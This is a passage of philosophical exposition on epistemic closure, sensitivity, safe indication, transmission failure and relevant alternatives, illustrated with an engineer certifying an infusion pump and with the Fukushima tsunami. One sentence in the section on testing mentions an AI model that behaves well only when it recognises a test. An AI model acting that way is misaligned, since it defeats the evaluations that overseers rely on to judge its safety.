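Anyone who accepts step 1 and rejects the conclusion has to reject step 2 or step 3. Step 2 is hard for a believer in sensitivity to reject, because equivalent claims are false in exactly the same situations. Nozick rejected step 3 and accepted that a person can know "*p* and *q*" without knowing *q*. This did not let him avoid the conclusion, because he also held that someone who knows *p* can know "*p* or *q*", and "*Safe* or *No Bad Chip*" is equivalent to *No Bad Chip*. Dretske accepted steps 2 and 3, and considered it fairly obvious that anyone who knows "*p* and *q*" knows *q*. Alspector-Kelly concludes that both theories are inconsistent as Nozick and Dretske stated them.

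John Hawthorne, who defends closure in a reply to Dretske, emphasizes this drawback. He argues that giving up closure means giving up the principle that people who know a conjunction are in a position to know its parts. He adds that Dretske's view fits badly with the idea that people should assert only what they know, since it would then be proper to assert *Safe* and refuse to assert something that obviously follows from it. Opponents of closure can answer that it is just as obvious that the engineer cannot learn about the chips by manipulating "and" and "or". This is a fair reply, but they still have to say which elementary inferences she may no longer trust.

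Saul Kripke's objection to Nozick builds on a case from Goldman (1976), *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, and needs no exotic deception. Henry is driving through a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at a real barn and believes that it is a barn. Most philosophers say that he does not know this, since he could easily have been looking at a fake. Kripke adds that the real barn is red and none of the fakes is. Henry's belief that it is a red barn is sensitive, because nothing else in the district looks like one. But his belief that it is a barn is not sensitive, because he might have been looking at a fake of another colour and been fooled. On Nozick's original condition, Henry therefore knows that it is a red barn but doesn't know that it is a barn.

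Dretske called this result an embarrassment and claimed that his own version avoids it. If Henry believes both that there is a barn and that it is red because he sees what looks like a red barn, he would not have that reason unless a barn were there, so he knows both things. Nozick can say the same once he takes account of the method Henry uses to form his beliefs. Alspector-Kelly objects that this restores closure by granting Henry both pieces of knowledge, when he seems to have neither because he has no idea that the red barns are all real. An inspector in a warehouse full of counterfeit chips would be in Henry's position if she took a chip from a blue tray and, unknown to her, counterfeiters never used blue trays.

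Barker and Adams argue that Dretske never needed to accept any of these drawbacks, because his theory implies closure after all. In their example, a boy called Jimmy sees a porpoise and recognises it. He has never seen a dolphinfish, and might well mistake one for a porpoise, but there are none in the area. He infers that the animal isn't a dolphinfish. His reason is that the animal is a porpoise, and this reason is conclusive because it would not be true if the animal were a dolphinfish. His mother Lisa, an expert on fish, can tell the two animals apart by looking, which Jimmy cannot do. Barker and Adams call her further achievement *contrastive* knowledge.

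By this reasoning, the engineer can also know *No Bad Chip* by inferring it from *Safe*, but she would know it only in Jimmy's way. A regulator who asks about counterfeit chips wants someone like Lisa, who could tell a good chip from a bad one.

### Safe indication

Steven Luper and Ernest Sosa replace Dretske's sensitivity condition with safe indication, which requires that, given the person's evidence, the claim could not easily have been false. The two conditions differ in which situations matter, although one may look like the other turned round. To test for sensitivity, we consider the nearest situation in which the claim is false, however far-fetched, whereas to test for safe indication we consider only situations that could easily have come about.

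The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that safe indication preserves closure. If *p* is true in every nearby situation in which the person has her evidence, and *p* entails *q*, then *q* is also true in all those situations.

The table applies both conditions to the pump, again excluding future nurses. A bad chip could not easily have reached the factory through a tight supply chain, but it could have got through a loose one as easily as any other fault.

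| Supply chain | Condition | *Safe* | *No Bad Chip* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | Sensitivity | met | not met |
| Tight | Safe indication | met | met |
| Loose | Sensitivity | not met | not met |
| Loose | Safe indication | not met | not met |

The conditions disagree only about *No Bad Chip*, and only when the supply chain is tight. They always agree about *Safe*, and whichever condition is right, whether the engineer knows that her pump is safe depends on how well the supplier controls its stock. Someone who rejects closure to avoid investigating the supplier therefore gains very little.

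Safe indication has its own awkward consequence, which is that if a bad chip could not easily have reached the factory, *No Bad Chip* meets the condition whatever the engineer bases it on, even her horoscope. Defenders reply that the condition is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, but her inference from *Safe* still contributes nothing to meeting it. Alspector-Kelly presses the point with a lottery in which a ball with one of your numbers on it has jammed in the cage. You could not now easily win, but you still don't seem to know that you will lose, because you have no idea that the ball is stuck. An engineer who has never looked into the supplier's controls is in a similar position. Even if the supply chain is tight, a regulator would want her to have found that out.

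Philosophers also dispute whether safe indication guarantees closure. Alspector-Kelly has constructed cases in which a person could easily have reached the same premise by a worse route, and so drawn the same conclusion when it was false. Defenders respond by counting the route to the premise as part of the basis for the conclusion, but philosophers disagree about whether that is legitimate.

### Why hazard analysis depends on closure

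An engineer who works through a list of hazards relies on multi-premise closure to combine her findings into *Safe*. A reviewer uses closure in the opposite direction when she finds that nobody has shown the chips to be sound and concludes that nobody has shown the pump to be safe. Her inference relies on the contrapositive of single-premise closure. Without it, the manufacturer could reply, "We agree that we don't know whether the chips are sound, but we do know that the pump is safe." If the manufacturer also accepts Nozick's view that one can know a conjunction without knowing each conjunct, it can sign a statement that all the hazards are under control while declining to sign one that says the chip hazard is under control.

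Dretske would not welcome this use of his theory. He accepts that when people know something, they also know most of what they recognize as following from it, and he exempts only what he calls *heavyweight* implications. To find one, he imagines a condition that is incompatible with the claim but would affect the senses exactly as if the claim were true. Brains in vats and disguised mules are examples. If we put tests in place of the senses, the bad chip is another. The exemption would then cover the faults that tests cannot find, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to ask about, and closure would hold only for the rest.

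None of this proves that closure is true. A regulator could reject it and still forbid the sale of a pump while a hazard on the list remains open. But the regulator could not justify this rule by saying that the open hazard prevents the manufacturer from knowing that the pump is safe. The regulator would have to specify what it requires beyond knowledge of *Safe*.

### Evidence that takes its conclusion for granted

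Dretske seems right that seeing stripes gives the father no reason to think that the animals are not disguised mules. We can agree with him about this and still accept closure because, as Klein pointed out, closure does not specify where the warrant for the conclusion comes from. The stronger idea, that the inference itself supplies a warrant, is called *transmission*.

Dretske illustrates the difference between closure and transmission with a bottle at a wine tasting. A guest glances at the bottle and sees that there is wine left. It follows that the bottle does not contain coloured water, but her glance gives her no reason to believe that, since coloured water would look the same. She knows it because she tasted the wine a few minutes ago. Closure holds because she knows both things, but transmission fails because she did not learn from what she saw that the bottle doesn't contain coloured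 water.

The philosopher Crispin Wright has explained when this happens. One of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on transmission discusses, concerns twins, Jessica and Jocelyn, whom nobody can tell apart. You see a girl who looks just like Jessica, conclude that she is Jessica, and infer that she is not Jocelyn. Her looks can support your first conclusion only if you already have some reason to think that she isn't Jocelyn, such as having heard that Jocelyn is abroad. The inference therefore gives you no new reason to think that she isn't Jocelyn. It would have given you one if you had read her name in her passport. The argument fails here because of the evidence it is used with, and it may be perfectly good with other evidence.

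Wright claims that evidence often supports a conclusion only in combination with background information. You can infer from a kettle's boiling that its contents are at about 100 °C only if you know that it holds water and that you are near sea level. When the conclusion entails part of the background information, the evidence cannot support that part by way of the conclusion, because you already needed that part to draw the conclusion. The engineer's case has this form. Her tests on new pumps are evidence about later years only if she already has reason to expect the parts to keep working, and a bad chip is an exception to that expectation. So she cannot use the tests to support *Safe* and then use *Safe* to support *No Bad Chip*.

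The philosopher James Pryor, in *When Warrant Transmits*, sets out the same reading of the zebra case, on which perhaps nobody could be warranted in believing that the animals are zebras without already having a separate warrant to believe that they are not disguised mules. But Pryor rejects Wright's general picture of perception, on which a person needs a prior warrant for thinking that her senses are not deceiving her. On his view, which he calls *dogmatism*, an experience of a hand in front of you justifies you in believing that there is a hand there, without the help of any other justified belief. Evidence that you are hallucinating would defeat this justification, but you need not rule out hallucination in advance. If that is right, you can infer from the hand that you are not a handless brain in a vat, and the inference gives you a reason to believe it.

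If fallible evidence always needs a prior warrant against the possibility that it is misleading, then that warrant, unless it is infallible, needs a prior warrant of its own. Alspector-Kelly argues that this regress can end only in infallible evidence, which people hardly ever have. Wright stops it with *entitlements*, which are warrants for relying on basic assumptions without any evidence, such as the assumption that there is a material world. He admits that this creates a problem he calls leaching. If nothing protects a person from the risk that a basic assumption is false, every belief she bases on it carries the same risk.

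The two views, however, lead to much the same advice about the pump. Wright's entitlements cover assumptions that nobody could investigate without already relying on them. The engineer can investigate the chips, so she has no such entitlement to assume that they are sound. Pryor's view is about how things look to a person. The engineer can see that a display reads 12 millilitres, but she needs background evidence to conclude that the pump will be safe in four years, whether or not Pryor is right about perception.

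Pryor also accepts that an argument can provide a reason for its conclusion and still be useless to anyone who doubts that conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* describes such arguments as lacking the power to resolve doubt. Someone who seriously wonders whether she is a brain in a vat should not trust her experience of a hand until she has settled the question. This matters in regulation because a regulator's job is to keep an open mind about whether the pump has lethal defects. If she hasn't made up her mind about the chips, she can't rely on tests that would come out the same whether or not the chips were bad, so the engineer can't persuade her by deducing *No Bad Chip* from *Safe*.

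### Easy knowledge

The main objection to views like Pryor's is that they seem to let the engineer use her rig's own results to establish that the rig is accurate. Stewart Cohen calls this the problem of easy knowledge. In Alspector-Kelly's version, someone looks at a thousand coloured cards, concludes each time that the card is the colour it appears to be, and infers that her colour vision is excellent.

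Part of the problem is that she could have predicted the result, because she was going to conclude that her eyes were reliable whatever colour the cards were. Alspector-Kelly bases his account of transmission failure on a similar observation. He compares such procedures to asking an informant whether she is sincere, since both an honest informant and a liar will answer yes. A procedure that would give the answer "yes" even if the true answer were "no" cannot warrant the belief that the answer is yes.

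This account requires less than Wright's. It explains why the engineer cannot learn about the chips by deducing *No Bad Chip* from her test results, since she would make the same deduction if the chips were bad. But it leaves open whether she needed to know about the chips before she could know *Safe*, so a person could accept it and still reject closure. The American philosopher Roger White has given a probabilistic argument that addresses this question. A single pump test illustrates it.

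### What one test can show

Suppose that before any testing the engineer assigns the following probabilities to a new model:

- 0.90 that it is safe,
- 0.09 that it is unsafe because of a fault that the test would detect,
- 0.01 that it is unsafe because of a fault that is invisible to the test, such as a bad chip.

Suppose also that a safe pump or one with only an invisible fault always passes the test, and a pump with a detectable fault always fails. The probability of a pass is then 0.90 + 0.01 = 0.91. If the pump passes, a detectable fault is ruled out, and the engineer divides each of the remaining probabilities by 0.91 so that they add up to one again.

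| | Before testing | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.900 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Unsafe, detectable | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe, invisible | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

The pass is good evidence that the pump is safe. It is also slight evidence that the pump has an invisible fault, because a pump with an invisible fault was certain to pass, while an average pump had only a 91 per cent chance. The probability that the pump has no invisible fault therefore falls from 0.990 to 0.989. Repeating the test would not change these probabilities, because any pump that can fail the test fails it the first time.

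White's argument is the general form of this calculation. Disguised mules would be certain to look like zebras, so the sight of stripes cannot make it less likely that the animals are disguised mules. If evidence for a claim has to raise its probability, the stripes are not evidence that there has been no disguise. Moreover, "these are zebras" entails "these are not disguised mules", so it can never be the more probable of the two. Putting these facts together for the pump gives

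> P(safe, given a pass) ≤ P(no invisible fault, given a pass) ≤ P(no invisible fault, before the test).

So no matter how many times the pump passes the test, the engineer cannot become more confident that it is safe than she was beforehand that it had no invisible fault. In the example, the limit is 0.99. This expresses numerically Wright's point that the strength of her prior reasons for dismissing invisible faults limits how much the test can support *Safe*.

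Brian Weatherson and others have published replies to White. Alspector-Kelly adds that if we measure warrant by probability alone, inference never supplies warrant. Anything that follows from a claim is already at least as probable as the claim, whether or not someone draws the inference. So the calculation may not explain how the zebra case differs from ordinary, useful deductions. The limit on the engineer's confidence doesn't depend on this dispute, since it follows from the rules of probability and the assumption that the test never detects a bad chip.

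Repeating the test can make up for chance misses, but it cannot raise the probability of *Safe* above what a single pass would give if the test never missed a detectable fault. Suppose the test misses a detectable fault one time in ten, purely by chance. One pass then raises the probability of *Safe* to 0.979, a second to 0.988 and a third to 0.989, which is the limit.

A broken rig is different because it makes the same mistake every time. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the rig is broken and passes every model. The first pass raises the probability of *Safe* to 0.984, and further passes of the same model on the same rig leave it there. A pass also makes it slightly more likely that the rig is broken, because a broken rig always gives one. If the engineer then tests fifty unrelated models, each with the same 9 per cent chance of a detectable fault, and all of them pass, the probability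 that the rig is broken rises from 5 to about 85 per cent. These passes should make her suspect the rig, although in the easy-knowledge story they made her more confident in it.

To raise the limit, she needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose all the invisible faults are bad chips, and X-rays detect four out of five bad chips and never flag a good one. If the chips pass, the probability of *Safe* rises from 0.989 to 0.998, which no amount of further bench testing could achieve. The same reasoning applies to any failure that doesn't change test results, including when an AI model behaves well only if it recognises a test.

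The engineer's figure of 0.01 for invisible faults must also have come from outside the test, whether from the supplier's records, industry figures on counterfeiting, or her own judgement. Suppose a colleague who distrusts the supplier puts it at 0.10, keeps 0.09 for detectable faults, and so starts with 0.81 for *Safe*. After a pass, his probability for *Safe* rises to 0.89, and it stays there however often they repeat the test. The test cannot settle their disagreement, because both gave the first pass a probability of 0.91, and after it both are certain that the pump will pass again.

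## Which possible failures may be set aside?

The engineer and her distrustful colleague disagree about a fault that their test cannot detect, so further testing will not show whether she may sign. But she may not need to rule that fault out. On the *relevant alternatives* account, a person knows a claim only if she can rule out the relevant alternatives to it, and she may ignore the others. If a bad chip is far-fetched enough, the engineer could know *Safe* after ruling out software errors and stuck sensors. It is hard to say what makes a failure far-fetched enough, and the answer matters because a manufacturer would like to ignore every expensive failure.

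### Hawks and barns

Gardiner's *Relevance and Risk* compares two birdwatchers in Appalachia who both correctly identify a red-shouldered hawk. Bertie knows what the bird is because he can see several white bands on its tail, and a broad-winged hawk has only one. Newla has never learned to count the bands, so she cannot rule out a broad-winged hawk and does not know what she is looking at. Neither of them could detect a lifelike robot hawk, but Bertie still knows what the bird is, because birdwatchers in Appalachia do not normally need to think about robots.

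Which alternatives matter can depend on where a person is. Henry, the driver in Goldman's example, knows that he is looking at a barn if he is in an ordinary district, but not if he is in one full of papier-mâché barn fronts. The barn causes his belief in the same way in both places. The *Lecture Supplement on Alvin Goldman's "Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge"* explains that Goldman therefore concluded that a causal link between fact and belief is not enough for knowledge, and that the belief must come from a process that would also avoid error in other relevant situations. The fakes make the situation in which Henry is looking at a front relevant, even though he has never heard of them. In the same way, one engineer might know *Safe* while a second with identical test reports does not, because the second buys her chips in a market full of counterfeits.

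Philosophers have not agreed on a general test of relevance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology*, Dretske and others hold that an alternative is relevant only if it is an objective possibility, while their opponents think that regarding it as a possibility can be enough. Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to rule out an alternative. On the strictest view, the engineer rules out a bad chip only if her evidence lets her know that there is none. On a looser view, she needs only a very good reason to believe that there is none. Stewart Cohen and Gail Stine accept a still looser standard, on which a belief that is rational without any evidence can suffice. A regulator could hardly accept that standard for the chips, since it would let the engineer "rule out" failures that nobody had looked into.

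### One list of alternatives or several

Dretske and Stine agree that the father at the zoo may ignore disguised mules when he says that the animals are zebras. Dretske thinks that disguised mules become relevant to the claim that the animals are not disguised mules, so the father does not know this second claim to be true. Stine objects that changing the alternatives between a premise and its conclusion is "some logical sin akin to equivocation". She holds the alternatives fixed, so if disguised mules are irrelevant to one claim, they are irrelevant to both. The father then knows both claims, and closure holds.

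*Epistemic Closure and Epistemic Logic I* (Holliday 2014) reports a reply that Mark Heller made on Dretske's behalf, based on how "if" works. "If the sensor stuck, the alarm would sound" can be true while "If the sensor stuck and the alarm were broken, the alarm would sound" is false. "If" has the same meaning in both sentences. Each sentence is about the nearest situations that fit its condition, and adding to the condition takes us to more distant ones. Heller thinks knowledge works similarly. A single ranking of situations applies throughout, but the nearest situations in which the animals are not zebras differ from the nearest ones in which they are disguised mules.

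Holliday puts these views into formal logic and works out what each implies. In his example, two medical students examine a patient who has a common condition. One runs laboratory tests that exclude another common condition with the same visible symptoms, while the other stops after a physical examination. Both make the right diagnosis, but their professor judges that only the student who ran the tests knows what the patient has. That student has not excluded a very rare disease that would give the same test results. She has read that this disease makes people immune to the common condition, so her diagnosis entails that the patient does not have the rare disease. Whether she knows that the patient does not have it depends on which possibilities she has to exclude.

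| What she must exclude | Knows the diagnosis | Knows that the rare disease is absent | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alternative | no | no | holds |
| The nearest alternatives to each claim | yes | no | fails |
| The alternatives on one fixed list | yes | yes | holds |

Under the "nearest alternatives" standard, someone can know a conjunction without knowing both its parts. The student knows "The patient has the common condition and does not have the rare disease", because her tests excluded the nearest way for it to be false, but she does not know that the patient does not have the rare disease. Dretske held that anyone who knows a conjunction knows its parts, so he could not accept this version of his own theory. Holliday finds the same kind of failure in Heller's and Nozick's theories, and in the simplest version of Sosa's, which takes no account of what a belief is based on. Of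 the theories he examines, only David Lewis's preserves closure completely, and only while the context stays the same.

A fixed list also has a drawback, which Holliday calls vacuous knowledge. If the rare disease is not on the list, the student knows that it is absent without having tested for it, and so does her classmate, who ran no laboratory tests at all. An engineer whose list omits bad chips would likewise know *No Bad Chip* before she opened the first box. Stine accepts this consequence, while Heller rejects it. Vacuous knowledge makes closure much less useful to a reviewer. If she asked whether the manufacturer knew that the chips were sound, it could say yes simply because bad chips were not on its list, so what determines the list matters a great deal.

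### Lewis's rules for ignoring

Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, gives rules for deciding which possibilities we may properly ignore. He is a contextualist, meaning he thinks the truth of "She knows" depends partly on the context in which somebody says it, much as the truth of "It is raining here" depends on where the speaker is. He also borrows a comparison from Peter Unger, in which a surface is flat if it has no bumps except those we are properly ignoring, and we ignore bigger bumps when we talk about a road than when we talk about a lens.

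On Lewis's definition, a person knows a claim if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those that we, the people discussing what she knows, are properly ignoring. *Possibilities Regained* (Piazza and Dolcini 2020) therefore restates the definition as an account of when the word "knows" applies to someone in a given context. Her evidence eliminates a possibility if she would not, in that possibility, have exactly the experiences and memories she has now. The definition is deliberately close to infallibilism, because Lewis thinks it sounds contradictory to say that someone knows something but might be wrong about it. He avoids scepticism by letting people ignore many possibilities, though four of his rules limit which ones.

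- By the rule of actuality, nobody may ignore what is actually the case. If the supplier has sold the manufacturer bad chips, that possibility is relevant even if no one has any reason to suspect it. The engineer cannot use this rule to decide what to investigate, because she would already have to know whether the chips were bad.
- By the rule of belief, nobody may ignore a possibility that the person believes, or ought to believe on her evidence, to a high enough degree. A delivery of chips with mismatched serial numbers could make counterfeiting relevant even if the engineer shrugged it off. Lewis lets the required degree fall as the cost of error rises, so a lethal fault needs less support than a flickering display. Even so, jurors in a murder trial may ignore the possibility that a well-trained dog fired the gun, unless the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog trainer.
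- By the rule of resemblance, if nobody may ignore one possibility, nobody may ignore another that strikingly resembles it. If a rival's pumps contain bad chips from the same supplier, the engineer may not ignore the possibility that hers do too. Lewis explains Henry's ignorance in this way: the possibility that he is looking at a fake resembles his actual situation, in which fakes are everywhere.
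- By the rule of attention, nobody is ignoring a possibility that they are attending to. Once someone has raised the question of bad chips, they are relevant for everyone in the conversation, however far-fetched they may be.

The rule of resemblance needs an exception. If the chips were bad and the engineer read the same reports, her situation would resemble the actual one at least in her evidence. If that resemblance counted, she could not ignore any possibility that her evidence fails to eliminate, and scepticism would follow. Lewis therefore excludes it. He thinks the exception makes sense given what people use knowledge claims for, but he grants that it seems ad hoc and that he does not know how to reword the rule to avoid that.

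His remaining rules let us presume, unless something suggests otherwise, that perception, memory and testimony are working, that a sample is representative, and that the best explanation of the evidence is the true one. They also let us ignore what everyone around us ignores, provided that they all know the others ignore it too. The engineer relies on these rules when she accepts the supplier's certificates, takes the few chips she opens to be typical, and leaves out a hazard that nobody in the industry lists.

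Lewis can then explain the argument about the chip without giving up closure. If the chips are sound and nothing suggests otherwise, the engineer knows both *Safe* and *No Bad Chip* before anyone mentions chips. Once someone does, the standard rises and she knows neither. She never knows *Safe* without knowing *No Bad Chip*, though she can seem to if we compare her knowledge of *Safe* before the question with her lack of knowledge of *No Bad Chip* after it.

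Lewis applies the same idea to a puzzle by Saul Kripke that bears on how people handle incident reports. If the engineer knows *Safe*, she can infer that any evidence against it is misleading, and misleading evidence seems to deserve no attention. She could then dismiss a nurse's report of a fatal overdose. Lewis replies that the report draws her attention to a possibility she had been ignoring, so she no longer knows *Safe* and can no longer disregard the report on that basis.

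### Asking a question and refusing to look

Under the rule of attention, a regulator can destroy the engineer's knowledge by asking "What about counterfeit chips?", without producing any evidence. Keith DeRose, another contextualist, gets a similar result from a different mechanism, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When someone asserts that the engineer does not know *No Bad Chip*, the standard for knowledge tends to rise until it requires sensitivity, and her belief about the chips is not sensitive.

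Lewis accepts this consequence. He wanted to explain why sceptical arguments are so hard to resist while we are thinking about them, and he concedes that someone who finds them easy to resist doesn't need the rule. He also thinks the effect can wear off. If a speaker raised a suspicion by mistake, everyone may tacitly agree to drop it, and soon they really are ignoring it again. But when a defence lawyer raises a far-fetched possibility that the jurors would prefer to ignore, Lewis thinks there may be no definite answer to whether they still know that the accused is guilty. He says the questions that matter to jurors are how strongly they should believe it and whether they should convict.

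That remark makes the rule much less important for the pump. The regulator learns nothing about the chips just by asking a question, so asking should not change his view of how likely a fatal overdose is or whether hospitals should buy the pump. If the engineer stops knowing *Safe* when he asks, knowledge in Lewis's sense is a poor guide to whether she may sign. The question may still be worth asking because it can lead her to notice that she never checked the supplier, but in that case her evidence was just as weak before he asked.

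The opposite worry is that a manufacturer could keep its knowledge by never discussing the chips. Lewis writes of a person who thinks up too many far-fetched possibilities, "He would have known more, had he been less imaginative." But silence will not help the manufacturer if the chips are bad, or if its existing evidence suggests that they are, because the rules of actuality and belief still apply. And while the regulator has counterfeit chips in mind, he cannot truthfully say that the engineer knows *Safe*, even if her company never mentions them.

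The rule of belief still leaves a gap, because it considers only the evidence a person has. A company that never asks its supplier for records may have no evidence that makes counterfeits relevant. It could then be better placed to claim knowledge than a more careful company that asked and received a slightly worrying answer.

Lewis can reply that the company that did not ask does know, but poorly. He may know that his cat Possum is not in the study after looking around without opening the desk drawers. If he opens them, he knows it better, because he has eliminated a possibility he would otherwise have had to ignore. His knowledge is then more likely to survive when someone asks about the drawers. X-raying the chips would improve the engineer's knowledge in the same way. Lewis also grants that nobody can claim knowledge that rests entirely on ignoring possibilities, because mentioning it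 draws attention to them. So the engineer might know *No Bad Chip* without having looked, but she could not truthfully say so, let alone certify it.

Lewis makes another suggestion that is harder to defend. Two philosophers on a bushwalk discuss many ways they might be deceived, yet they know where they are going. Lewis explains this by dividing each of them into compartments, one of which attends to sceptical possibilities while another finds the way. If we must say what the whole person knows, he suggests, it is whatever any compartment knows. *Compartmentalized Knowledge* argues that this conflicts with Lewis's central idea, that attention to possible errors makes knowledge disappear. If we applied the suggestion to a company, the company would still know that the pump was safe while its engineers were worrying about counterfeit chips, because its sales department had never heard of them.

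### Gardiner's threshold

Gardiner keeps the idea that some possibilities are too remote to matter, but she drops the rule of attention. She mainly asks when evidence is good enough to act on a claim, and she leaves open whether the same conditions apply to knowledge. Her focus on action suits the engineer's problem, since hospitals will act on the engineer's signature.

Gardiner distinguishes *eliminating* an alternative from *addressing* it. Evidence eliminates an alternative when it lets a person tell the truth apart from that alternative, which it rarely does completely. For example, the tail Bertie sees rules out an ordinary red-tailed hawk, but not one with painted feathers. Evidence *addresses* an alternative if it eliminates some of the more specific possibilities within that alternative and the rest are remote enough to disregard. Gardiner calls this boundary the *disregardability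 threshold*, and she thinks it moves outwards as the consequences of error become more serious.

A counterfeit chip, for example, might be a crude copy that fails within a week, a copy whose circuits look wrong on an X-ray, or a copy that passes every inspection and fails after three years. Bench tests rule out the first and X-rays rule out the second. The engineer has addressed counterfeiting only if the third lies beyond the threshold for setting a possible failure aside. Otherwise, she needs evidence that bears on the third in particular, such as a record of who has handled the chips since they left the factory.

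Gardiner considers several features that might make a possibility more or less remote. One is whether it is a normal source of error, as broad-winged hawks are for people trying to identify red-shouldered ones. By this standard, keying mistakes are not remote. Another is whether the evidence suggests it, even if the evidence is misleading. Suppose an anonymous tip says that a man called Ted is planning to shoot people in a classroom. The police must not disregard this possibility when they judge whether the classroom is safe, even if Ted would never do it.

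Convention can matter too, because people learn from those around them which possibilities to take seriously, and these conventions differ between professions. If a child seems to have died in a trampoline accident, a counsellor can disregard the possibility that a parent killed the child, but a police investigator cannot. Gardiner also explores, without endorsing, the ideas that the truth is never remote and that moral considerations can make an alternative less remote.

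Mentioning a possible failure in passing does not change how remote it is. If it did, Gardiner argues, whether someone may rely on a belief would depend on what had just been said. The regulator's question about chips therefore does not change the engineer's position unless it comes with evidence.

Persistent doubts are harder to set aside, because the fact that competent people take a possibility seriously can be evidence for it. Gardiner uses this to analyse gaslighting, as when a husband keeps hinting that his wife's sister visits only for money, until the wife can no longer responsibly dismiss the idea. A rival manufacturer might spread doubts about a pump in the same way, so the engineer has to judge whether people share a doubt because they have grounds for it or because somebody gains from repeating it. Misconduct can also make a possibility harder to dismiss. When one police officer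 lies in court, it becomes less far-fetched that other officers are lying, and one forged certificate makes it less far-fetched that the supplier's other paperwork is forged.

Dividing possibilities into smaller ones creates a difficulty for Gardiner's method. Suppose an engineer divides "some part of the pump is defective" into ten thousand independent defects, each with a probability of one in a hundred thousand. Each may look remote enough to disregard, but the probability that the pump has at least one of them is nearly 10 per cent. Gardiner can reply that low probability does not make a possibility remote, and that a defect of a kind that normally occurs in pumps is close even if it is rare. On Lewis's account, a highly specific possibility can count as relevant at a lower probability, and if one of the defects is actually present, nobody may ignore those that strikingly resemble it.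 On either view, the engineer has to consider the defects as a group before she disregards any one of them.

### Three rings in a courtroom

In *The Reasonable and the Relevant*, Gardiner applies the same framework to three legal standards of proof. In the United States, most civil cases require a *preponderance of evidence*, some require *clear and convincing evidence*, and criminal convictions require proof *beyond reasonable doubt*. Gardiner treats these standards as three concentric rings around the claim. To meet a higher standard, a party must address more remote alternatives, but courts need not consider any outside the outermost ring. She objects to the way people often interpret the standards as probabilities, with about 50 per cent for a preponderance and 90 or 95 per cent for proof beyond reasonable doubt, because evidence can make a claim very probable without addressing a relevant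 alternative.

Suppose a patient has died of an overdose and the hospital claims the pump malfunctioned. The obvious alternative is that a nurse typed the wrong number. If the pump's log shows that she typed the right one, this might be enough for a preponderance of evidence. For clear and convincing evidence, the hospital might also have to address whether the log belongs to another patient's infusion. For proof beyond reasonable doubt, it might have to address whether someone altered the log afterwards. None of the standards would require it to rule out that a foreign intelligence service swapped the pump during the night.

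Gardiner keeps the rings fixed throughout a trial. She rejects Lewis's shifting standard for legal proof, because proof should not depend on how inventive the defence lawyer is, or be lost and regained as the conversation changes. Her rings are therefore a better model than Lewis's standard for an institution that has to announce its requirements in advance. But Gardiner does not offer a complete theory of remoteness, so two people who accept her framework can still disagree about which ring a particular failure belongs in.

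### The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

Before anyone builds a nuclear plant, regulators decide which possible failures its designers must address. A *design-basis accident* is one that the designers must show the plant can withstand without releasing more radioactive material than the rules permit. The design basis also includes natural events of a stated size, such as an earthquake or a flood. Designers do not have to show that the plant would survive anything worse undamaged, although regulators may require measures to limit the damage. This gives designers a definite task, which a critic cannot enlarge merely by describing a larger flood. But completing the task shows only that the plant is safe *if* nothing exceeds the design basis, so to conclude that the plant is safe, designers also need the premise that nothing will exceed it.

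That premise was false at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The original design allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile reached at a nearby port in 1960. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised its estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and to 6.1 metres in 2009. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground about 10 metres above sea level.

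In 2002, however, a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, concluded that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that such an earthquake could produce a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the site. According to the Japanese government's investigation committee, TEPCO's managers doubted that so large a wave would come. They asked the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question, and did not tell the regulator about the figure until 7 March 2011. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) notes that TEPCO took no additional protective measures in the meantime. On 11 March, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami that reached 14 to 15 metres at the plant. The water disabled nearly all the emergency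 power supply, and the cores of three reactors melted.

A wave of that height was a relevant alternative in 2008 under Lewis's rule of actuality, because it was going to come. So nobody knew that the site would stay dry, but nobody could have used the rule to find that out. Goldman's approach gives a similar answer, because the plant faced a trench that could produce such waves. This mattered whether or not TEPCO believed it, just as the fake barns matter even though Henry has not heard of them.

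TEPCO could have applied the rule of belief at the time, because it had an official assessment and its own calculation based on it. These did not make the wave likely in any given year, but with so much at stake Lewis would not require much support. The rule of resemblance leads to the same conclusion, since geologists had found sand left by a great tsunami in 869 on the coastal plain to the north. The rule of attention also makes the wave relevant, at least for the managers who met to discuss it. But discussing a 100-metre wave would have made that relevant too, so this rule cannot explain what was wrong with their decision.

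On Gardiner's account, the evidence conflicted with the convention. The engineers' standard method relied on the record of past tsunamis, and by that convention a large one starting off Fukushima was a remote possibility. The International Atomic Energy Agency thought that a wider assumption contributed to the accident: that Japanese plants were so safe that nobody needed to consider an accident on this scale. Gardiner has no general rule for such conflicts, but her example of the tip about Ted suggests that credible evidence of a disaster should prevail over a habit of disregarding it. TEPCO asked for a study but kept the reactors running behind the existing defences while it waited. It was therefore still relying on the claim that the site would not flood, although nobody had yet addressed the possibility that it would.

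The earthquake was larger than the one TEPCO had modelled, so the exact scenario it calculated never happened. But the more general possibility that mattered was seawater rising above the level of the site, whatever the cause. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission, which called the accident "manmade" in its 2012 report, found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that such a flood could cut off all power at the plant. Under Japan's design guidelines, designers did not have to consider a long loss of all alternating-current power, on the assumption that someone would soon repair the lines or the emergency generators. That assumption was more plausible for a storm that brought down a power line than for a flood that wrecked the generators and switchgear together. The designers had set aside a great flood and a long loss of power as two separate remote possibilities,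 but the flood made the loss of power almost certain.

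## Do higher stakes demand stronger evidence?

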